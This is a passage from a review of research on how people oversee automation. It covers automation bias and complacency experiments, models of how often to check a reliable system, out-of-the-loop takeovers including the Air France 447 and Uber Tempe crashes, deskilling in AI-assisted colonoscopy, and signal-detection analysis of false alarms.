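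Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

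Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the unaided students on events where the aid was right, and about six fewer where it was wrong or silent. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on which events do the most damage. The simulator counted all events equally, but in an aircraft or a chemical plant, the few cases that the software gets wrong may well be the unusual and dangerous ones.

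On average, these students guessed that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Those who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. People can apparently depend heavily on software even when they underestimate its reliability.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed both lines of research and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and are linked by attention. A busy person shifts attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and then has less information when the automation fails. The same person may act on a recommendation without checking the gauge, or may look at the gauge without taking in that it contradicts the recommendation. On this account, errors of omission closely resemble the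 missed failures in Parasuraman's simulator, since in both cases the person takes the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well.

In one account, people stop checking because of an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. This explains why workload matters so much, and why experts make these errors as well as beginners. The account is a synthesis of earlier experiments, and most of its parts would fit other explanations too. In particular, it may be perfectly sensible to move attention away from something that rarely needs it.

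### When checking less often is right

In 2000 the engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to blaming people for complacency. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". They argued that a person with several tasks should check a reliable system less often than an unreliable one. Anyone who checks only occasionally will sometimes miss a failure, so a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency.

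A simple inspection model can illustrate the point, with invented numbers. Suppose that an overseer checks a machine every T hours and that each check costs c. Failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and an undetected failure costs d per hour until the next check reveals it. The checks then cost c/T per hour on average. A failure begins, on average, halfway between two checks and so lasts T/2 hours, which makes the average cost of failures λdT/2 per hour. The total is smallest when

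T = √(2c / (λd))

If a check costs $1, an undetected failure costs $50 per hour, and the machine fails once in 100 hours (λ = 0.01), the best interval between checks is 2 hours. If the machine fails once in 10,000 hours (λ = 0.0001), the best interval is 20 hours, so a machine that is a hundred times more reliable should be checked a tenth as often.

With the more reliable machine, an overseer who checks every 20 hours leaves a failure undiscovered for ten hours on average, at a total cost of about 0.1 per hour. Checking every 2 hours would find failures sooner, but the total cost would be about five times as high. An overseer who checked only every 100 hours would be complacent, at a total cost of about 0.26 per hour. A failure found after 15 hours could have occurred under either the 20-hour or the 100-hour routine, so an investigator would need to know how often the overseer normally checked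 to tell them apart.

Merritt and colleagues point out that many researchers have inferred complacency from a missed or late response, which is circular if complacency is supposed to explain the miss. The alternative is to work out the best rate of checking and compare people's actual rate with it.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson used previously reported data from a flight simulation with one automated task and calculated the best way to divide attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor detection. In their model, unlike the inspection model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. The right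 rate of checking evidently depends on how the modeller describes the task and its costs.

Participants in Parasuraman's simulator had ten seconds to catch each software failure, so someone who checked the gauges every twenty seconds would catch only about half. That might be a reasonable rate for someone told to concentrate on something else. But people whose software varied in reliability caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at their other jobs, which suggests that the others had attention to spare. The experiment shows that constant reliability lowers detection, but it is much weaker evidence that the participants were careless, because nobody had told them how serious a missed malfunction would be.

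The argument for checking less also assumes that the overseer knows the failure rate. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analyses three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The adviser's true reliability changed without warning in most versions of the task. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The adviser's latest answer also had a large effect on their estimates.

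The students had far better information than most overseers get, since they received the correct answer every time. An overseer whose machine fails once in 10,000 hours could work full time for five years without seeing a failure. That experience would barely help the overseer tell the machine from one that fails a tenth as often, or notice that a software update has made it worse. An organisation that pools records from many machines can better estimate the failure rate and set the interval between checks. It also has more reason to get the interval right, because the overseer does the work of every check while other people may suffer most of the harm from a failure.

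Finally, the inspection model assumes that damage builds up steadily, which is not true of an implosion at the methanol tank. If a single undetected failure can do irreversible harm within minutes, people cannot realistically check often enough to prevent it, and the plant also needs an automatic safety system.

### What researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared several kinds of instruction, and Skitka's NASA report gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment involved 144 students and the same imperfect aid. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. A third group was taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with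 every instruction.

The on-screen reminder made no detectable difference. Students who were told that they could verify obeyed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, those told that they must verify obeyed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias obeyed 2.59. Teaching people about automation bias therefore reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with telling them that they could verify, though many errors remained. None of the training reduced errors of omission. One likely reason is that when the aid fails to announce an event, people have no instruction to prompt a check.

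Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but this result suggests that they can reduce one of its two parts, at least among students during an experiment.

Skitka's team also tested whether a second person helps. The 48 pairs they studied made just as many errors of both kinds as 48 people working alone. The second person could not monitor full-time, because the experimenters had also assigned that person 75 multiplication problems, but real co-pilots have other duties too. Casner and Schooler (2015) describe an airliner crash at San Francisco in which four pilots were in the cockpit, twice the usual number. None of them noticed that the airspeed was falling, although a simple instrument directly in front of them showed it. The speed callouts that Hutchins describes work only if someone reads the airspeed.

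Holding people accountable for their performance has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots whom the researchers had made accountable did not perform significantly better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the data afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case an employer could not increase checking by imposing accountability. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming information that had never been there, so an overseer's own report of having checked is weak evidence.

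An employer might instead try to choose people who are inclined to check. Merritt and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire for this purpose and gave it to 475 people online. Those with more favourable attitudes to monitoring said they would check automation more often in imaginary situations (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers did not observe anyone monitoring automation, so the questionnaire is some way from being useful in hiring.

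Experiencing failure helps somewhat. In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, Parasuraman's team switched off the gauge software and changed nothing else. The people who had worked with constant software then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with variable software. Their earlier habits seem to have persisted despite clear evidence that the software had stopped working. Ordinary practice does not solve the problem either, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. The variable-software group's better results suggest that trainers should expose people to failures at unpredictable times before they settle into a routine, although the experiment did not test such training.

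Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, doubts that training or motivation could ever produce continuous vigilance. He cites evidence that attention fluctuates in rhythms people cannot stop, and that even military personnel and experienced meditators have lapses. His paper is a commentary and does not test any remedy, but if he is right, changing the job should achieve more than urging people to concentrate.

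One remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested two ways of deciding when to do this. One followed a model of when the person would need it, and the other responded to how well the person was performing. Both improved people's monitoring of the automation. In their 1992 report, the team had alternated ten minutes of automation with periods of manual work to test whether frequent switching does harm. People did no worse when a task came back to them than they had before it was automated. However, an organisation that hands tasks back loses some of the labour savings it bought the automation for.

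## What happens when automation fails and a person must take over?

Handing a task back to overseers from time to time gives them practice and a reason to pay attention. Even overseers who never get the task back may have to take it over without warning if the automation fails. After automation has done the work for a while, people have difficulty noticing, understanding and handling a failure. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

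### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over in abnormal conditions. Because the operator no longer does the easier work, they lose the practice that prepared them for these harder tasks.

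Physical skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while beginners overshoot and correct, making the process swing around the target. An operator who has lost this skill also has trouble telling what is causing the swings. If the pressure in a methanol tank swings after the operator moves the nitrogen valve, the cause could be the original fault or the operator's own clumsy correction.

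Operators also need to know how the plant behaves, and Bainbridge thought that people learn this mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Without practice, they can remember or use little of what they are taught in a classroom. In 1983, many automated plants had overseers who had once run the process by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would not have.

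Even an expert needs time to find out what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions that would help them later, rather than a list of readings. An operator who must take over from automation immediately has much less of this knowledge to act on.

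A takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator may need to take unusual actions. The operator should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier.

Bainbridge saw another problem with monitoring besides lapses of attention. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer uses more variables and works faster than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens. The overseer can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and may not know enough to do that. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the methanol tank had a slowly growing leak, the controller would keep opening the nitrogen valve, and the pressure would look normal until the valve could open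 no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to detect unusual movements like this and to fail obviously rather than gradually.

If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the automation can shut it down when something goes wrong. A failure that does its damage within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge wrote that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. With slower failures, a well-practised manual response can give operators time to think. Operators could practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to include general strategies as well as set responses. The most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training, because their operators get the least practice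 at work.

Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. She called monitoring without such skill "one of the worst types" of job, boring but with a lot of responsibility.

*Ironies of Automation* cites scattered studies to support its argument but doesn't test it, and one part of the argument could be true even if another is false. For example, a pilot may still fly well but not know what the autopilot has been doing. Experimenters have mostly studied this loss of awareness rather than the loss of skill, because they can produce it in an afternoon, while skills may take months to fade.

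### Experiments with people out of the loop

The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) uses Endsley and Kiris's definition, under which a person is out of the loop after losing at least part of their situation awareness.

Endsley and Kiris studied automation failure in 1995 using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules to recommend or make decisions. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. If so, giving an overseer all the information will not fully solve the problem, because people take in information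 differently when they have to use it.

Gouraud and colleagues describe similar results from other laboratories. Wickens and Kessel found that people removed from control of a system reacted to problems more slowly and less accurately. In a study by Endsley and Rodgers, air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. Inexperience cannot explain their results, since they were professionals, but they were not taking over from a machine.

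It is less clear which part of the work people need to keep doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer, with 30 participants. When the computer carried out the actions, performance improved in normal operation, but people recovered less well after the computer failed. This suggests that carrying out actions helps people stay ready to take over, even if a computer chose those actions.

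### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation puts people out of the loop, more automation should put them further out. More automation should also improve routine work but make performance worse when the automation fails. Drawing on the idea that taller trees fall harder, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation.

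Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, or if it also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing the situation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means the outcome consistently rose with more automation, and −1 means it consistently fell.

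| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but only five of the nine experiments with a breakdown found worse performance with more automation. The ranks also depend only on whether a difference was statistically significant, so the averages show how consistently performance fell after a breakdown but not by how much.

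Automation seemed to harm people's performance after a breakdown most when the software went beyond analysing the situation and began to choose the action. Across experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovering from a failure matters. But only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a breakdown, which is little support for a general design rule.

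Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the effect applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that these four show little sign of the trade-off. This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis but weak evidence against the effect, because only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after the automation broke down. That experiment found no difference between degrees of automation.

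Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four control-room studies run in realistic simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched videos, logs, interviews and performance scores for times when operators had lost touch with the process. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred.

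Two experiments in 2002 compared degrees of automation in software that helps operators carry out written procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in one place but say elsewhere that most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the software. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about professional crews.

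The second experiment did use licensed crews. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall. Automation again had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not test a failure of automation, because a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults may well help them manage this one, and more of it may help more. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to switch the software off or make it give wrong advice. They also did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare it with performance when automation fails.

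Wickens and colleagues also question how the experiment measured situation awareness. The crews judged which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the measure had detected differences in another experiment at the same laboratory, but this does not show that it measures whether operators know the valve is open. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a moderate effect. And the crews reported having more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

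The objection about what failed is the most serious, though it also narrows where the lumberjack effect applies. If the effect occurs only when the automation itself breaks down, it does not cover a plant fault that working automation cannot handle, which was Bainbridge's main concern. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) similarly argues that defining failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what such theories can explain. In *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, Skraning (2024) describes a laboratory for studying less clear-cut failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other.

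Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that "degree of automation" has a definite meaning outside the laboratory. Several airlines wrote rules that ranked their autopilot settings from less to more automated, then dropped the rules because pilots combine the features in ways that fit no single ranking. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic power-plant scenarios by degree of automation, using records of what the automation did, they could justify almost any order.

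There is reasonably good evidence of the trade-off among students whose automation stops working during a simple task, but little good evidence for or against it among trained crews in complex plants. The second 2002 experiment found no harm, but its software never failed, so designers can't rely on it to show that a professional crew would cope with a failure.

### Regaining the controls and regaining understanding

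Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies. Researchers usually measured takeover time from the car's request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. It averaged about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

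Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) report the same two influences in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, based on their review of research on automation. People take longer to resume control when they feel no time pressure or are doing several things at once. A long takeover time is not always a bad sign, because a driver with twenty seconds to spare may sensibly look around before touching the wheel.

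A short takeover time can be misleading too. Grabbing the wheel is a practised movement that drivers can make with almost no knowledge of the traffic. To steer well, they have to know where the other cars are, how fast they are moving and what they will probably do. Learning much of this takes several seconds of looking around. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than a kilometre in 40 seconds.

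Laboratory takeovers usually begin with a signal from the car, but in ordinary driving people often have to decide for themselves when to take over. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which require the driver to watch the road at all times. Many took over because they expected the car to fail, before it had done anything wrong. Nordhoff recruited them from online forums and did not measure how often they took over, but the interviews show that some drivers anticipate failures, which takeover times don't measure.

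Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) restates Bainbridge's problem as an "automation conundrum", in which a system's overseers become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully as the system becomes more reliable. Having more time to take over helps only if people use it to find out what is going on, which the crew of an airliner failed to do in 2009.

### Air France 447

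On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the measured speeds disagreed, the aircraft's computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust control, and switched to a control mode without the usual stall protection.

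The computers had correctly detected that the speed readings were unreliable, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. The pilots heard the autopilot disconnect, saw a speed reading fall sharply and received messages about the consequences. They had to work out the cause from these signs, and they quickly identified part of it. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds.

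The standard response was to hold a set angle and engine power until the speed readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the wings had stalled and the aircraft was beginning to fall.

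The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Around the same time, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depended on the angle at which air met the wing, and the software rejected measurements of this angle when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. Later, when the pilot flying lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, so it seemed to be caused by the right action and stopped by the wrong one. The cockpit had no display of the angle.

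The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. At one point the pilot flying said he had the impression that they were going very fast, and he extended the air brakes. The altimeter correctly showed that they were falling. The crew could have worked out what was wrong by comparing the height, nose angle and engine power, but they never did. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

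Much of this matches Bainbridge's account. The co-pilots took over suddenly, in an unusual situation, and had to judge whether the aircraft's behaviour came from a fault or from their own actions. The BEA found that neither had been trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings. But lack of practice is only part of the explanation, since other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. Better training might have prevented the climb, and a stall warning that kept sounding might have helped the crew recover.

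The accident is also hard to place in the debate about what counts as a failure of automation, because the autopilot disconnected as its designers intended and the stall warning followed its rules. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how well the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when the automation "performs as designed" and an accident still results. Here, the computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and a plain message to that effect would have spared the pilots the first step of the diagnosis.

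### The Uber crash in Tempe

The automation on Air France 447 handed over control at once, and the crew had several minutes to recover. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, the safety driver behind the wheel of an Uber test car had a fifth of a second to take over after the alert. The car was driving itself at about 70 kilometres per hour when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed and when.

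| Seconds before impact | What the software had worked out | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Drove on |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Drove on |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision that steering could not avoid | Held back from braking for one second |
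| 0.2 | Still predicted a collision | Began to slow and sounded an alert |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay so the car would not brake hard for hazards that were not there.

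The software detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, but it did not show the safety driver that it was tracking something it could not identify. The alert sounded when the car was about four metres from Herzberg. Even a driver who responded in the average 2.7 seconds would have hit her long before touching the brake.

The alert was useless in practice, so the driver had to rely on watching the road. The NTSB found that she had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before the impact. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

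The NTSB also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. The company had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both changes removed a possible check on the software and left one person to catch its mistakes. Uber had cameras pointing at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, so it had little idea how well they were watching.

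### Do people lose skills they once had?

Neither accident shows that anyone had lost a skill. The Air France co-pilots had never had the relevant training at high altitude, and the Uber driver knew how to brake. To show a loss, researchers have to compare people's performance with the earlier performance of the same people or similar ones.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to fade, and in this small group the mental skills seemed weaker. The pilots had no test results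 from earlier in their careers, so the experiment could not measure how much either kind of skill had faded.

The best-known study of skill loss with AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, followed four centres in Poland that began using AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

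The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the fall. Chance would not easily explain it either, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the AI arrived, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it, which made it harder for doctors to reserve it for particular patients.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, though. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier or more tired in the later months. Doctors with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period, which suggests that something else changed. AI of this kind raised detection in many earlier trials, so the doctors' dependence on it does not easily explain a lower rate while they were using it.

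Even if the AI caused the fall, the reason may be habit rather than lost skill. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so searched less carefully when it was off. Habits seem to have persisted in the same way in Parasuraman's simulator after the experimenters switched off the gauge software. A habit like this might disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by randomly choosing which doctors get the AI, testing all of them on the same recorded examinations before and after, and testing them again once the AI has been off for some time.

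## When is an alert worth heeding?

When the software in the Polish colonoscopy study marks a possible growth, the doctor decides whether it is one. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed arrangements like this, in which an automated monitor applies preset rules to its readings and alerts a human monitor. If the person looks only after an alert, the software and the person are two detectors in series. A fault then goes unaddressed if the software misses it or the person ignores the alert.

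### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector tells real signals from noise. One of its first applications to human perception was wartime radar, according to Hanover College's teaching page *Signal Detection Theory*. A radar operator had to decide whether a brief spot of light was an aircraft. An operator who reported faint spots would miss fewer aircraft but raise more false alarms than one who reported only the brightest, though both could be equally good at telling aircraft from noise.

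The theory therefore separates a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it tells the two apart, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it signals. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the same measures work for a person, a machine or both together. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

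The hit rate is the share of faults that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that trigger one. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). A detector with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a d′ of about 3.3, while one that guesses has a d′ of 0. Moving the alert threshold raises or lowers both rates together and leaves d′ unchanged.

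The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that a reading implies a probability q of a fault, that a miss costs M, and that a false alarm costs A. Staying silent then costs qM on average and sounding the alert costs (1 − q)A, so the alert should sound when

q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert should sound whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. The base rate matters because the same reading implies a lower chance of a fault when faults are rarer. A slight fall in pressure at the methanol tank might justify an alarm if the controller fails every week, but not if it fails once in ten years.

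### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 checks has a fault, and that the alert sounds for 95 per cent of faults and 5 per cent of fault-free checks, as above. In a million checks, it sounds for 950 of the 1,000 faults and gives 49,950 false alarms in the 999,000 fault-free checks. Only about 1.9 per cent of the alerts, or 1 in 54, are real. This share is the alert's positive predictive value.

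Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent raises the share of alerts that indicate a real fault to about 49 per cent, if the hit rate stays at 95 per cent. An engineer cannot achieve this just by raising the threshold, because the hit rate would fall too. The table assumes that readings with and without a fault follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread.

| Alert | Faults detected out of 1,000 | False alarms per million checks | Share of alerts that are real |
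|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Same sensitivity, higher threshold | about 580 | 999 | 37% |
| Better sensitivity | 950 | 999 | 49% |

People find this calculation hard to do with percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment in which 48 physicians tried to work out what a positive medical test meant. They answered correctly in 10 per cent of cases when they received the information as probabilities, and in 46 per cent when they received it as counts of patients.

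A threshold can be right even when few of its alerts are real. On the same assumptions, the original threshold is best if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the best threshold would detect about 830 of the faults and produce about 9,500 false alarms, so 8 per cent of the alerts would be real.

A false alarm also wastes more time when it is harder to check. An overseer can sometimes check an alarm by glancing at another gauge, but at the milk factory described earlier, checking a container required a ladder and took fifteen minutes. At that rate, 49,950 false alarms would take almost 12,500 hours to check.

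If the overseer checks every alert using a separate source that is as accurate as the software, the pair will act on about 2,500 false alarms instead of 49,950. About 27 per cent of their interventions will be justified. But the overseer will wrongly dismiss some correct alerts, so missed faults will rise from 50 to about 98.

These figures assume that the overseer checks the last alert as carefully as the first. But false alarms can change how people respond to later alerts, so the best threshold for the software alone may not be the best for the person and software together. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe report Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an alert may do better than a person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

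### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when the alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting while no alert sounds. An overseer can have good reason for one without the other. With the original alert in the example, only 1 alert in 54 signals a real fault, but only about 1 in 19,000 checks that raise no alert misses one.

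This suggests that false alarms and misses cause different problems. False alarms should make people respond to alerts more slowly or ignore them altogether. Misses should make people keep checking the gauges while the alert is silent, which takes attention from their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested alerts with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge that the experimenters had made hard to read. The gauge showed a fault in half the trials. Some students worked without an aid and some had a perfect voice alert. The rest had one of two alerts that were right in 60 per cent of trials. One never missed a fault but gave a false alarm in 32 of 40 fault-free trials, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of 40 faults. The students knew which kind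 of error to expect.

Misses had the predicted effect. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect alert. They also kept watching the gauge and noticed about 95 per cent of the faults that the alert missed, but their tracking suffered as a result.

False alarms hurt performance more than predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds to respond to real alerts, compared with 0.91 seconds for unaided students in equivalent trials. They still agreed with about a third of the false alarms. Even before any alert had sounded, they tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alert. Their alert never missed a fault, so they had no reason to look at the gauge during this time. False alarms apparently reduced their reliance on the alert as well as their compliance with it.

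Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people who hear many of them decide that the whole system is unreliable. The frequent voice alerts may also have distracted the students, and the experiment could not separate these explanations. Each group had only about eight students. But an earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), found a similar shift of attention towards the gauges when false alarms were common.

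Wickens and Colcombe's results were more favourable to false alarms. Their student pilots kept a cursor steady while a traffic display warned of aircraft that would come too close. For twelve pilots, the software made equal numbers of false alarms and misses. For another twelve, its alert threshold was lower, and it made four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group was much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic (a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89) and kept the cursor steadier, but responded about a second later in some conditions.

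Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They also warned against applying the result to systems in which most alerts are false, because about 70 per cent of the alerts in their false-alarm-prone version were real. The share was 56 per cent in Dixon's experiment. Colcombe's dissertation, on four experiments with the same kind of traffic display, reports worse tracking when false alarms were more frequent. A designer can reasonably accept some extra false alarms to avoid misses, but these experiments do not support an alert that is false 53 times out of 54.

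### Responding to some alarms and ignoring others

In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues found that most people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. According to Schuler, just under 10 per cent of the participants instead ignored every alarm when a quarter were true, or responded to every alarm when three-quarters were.

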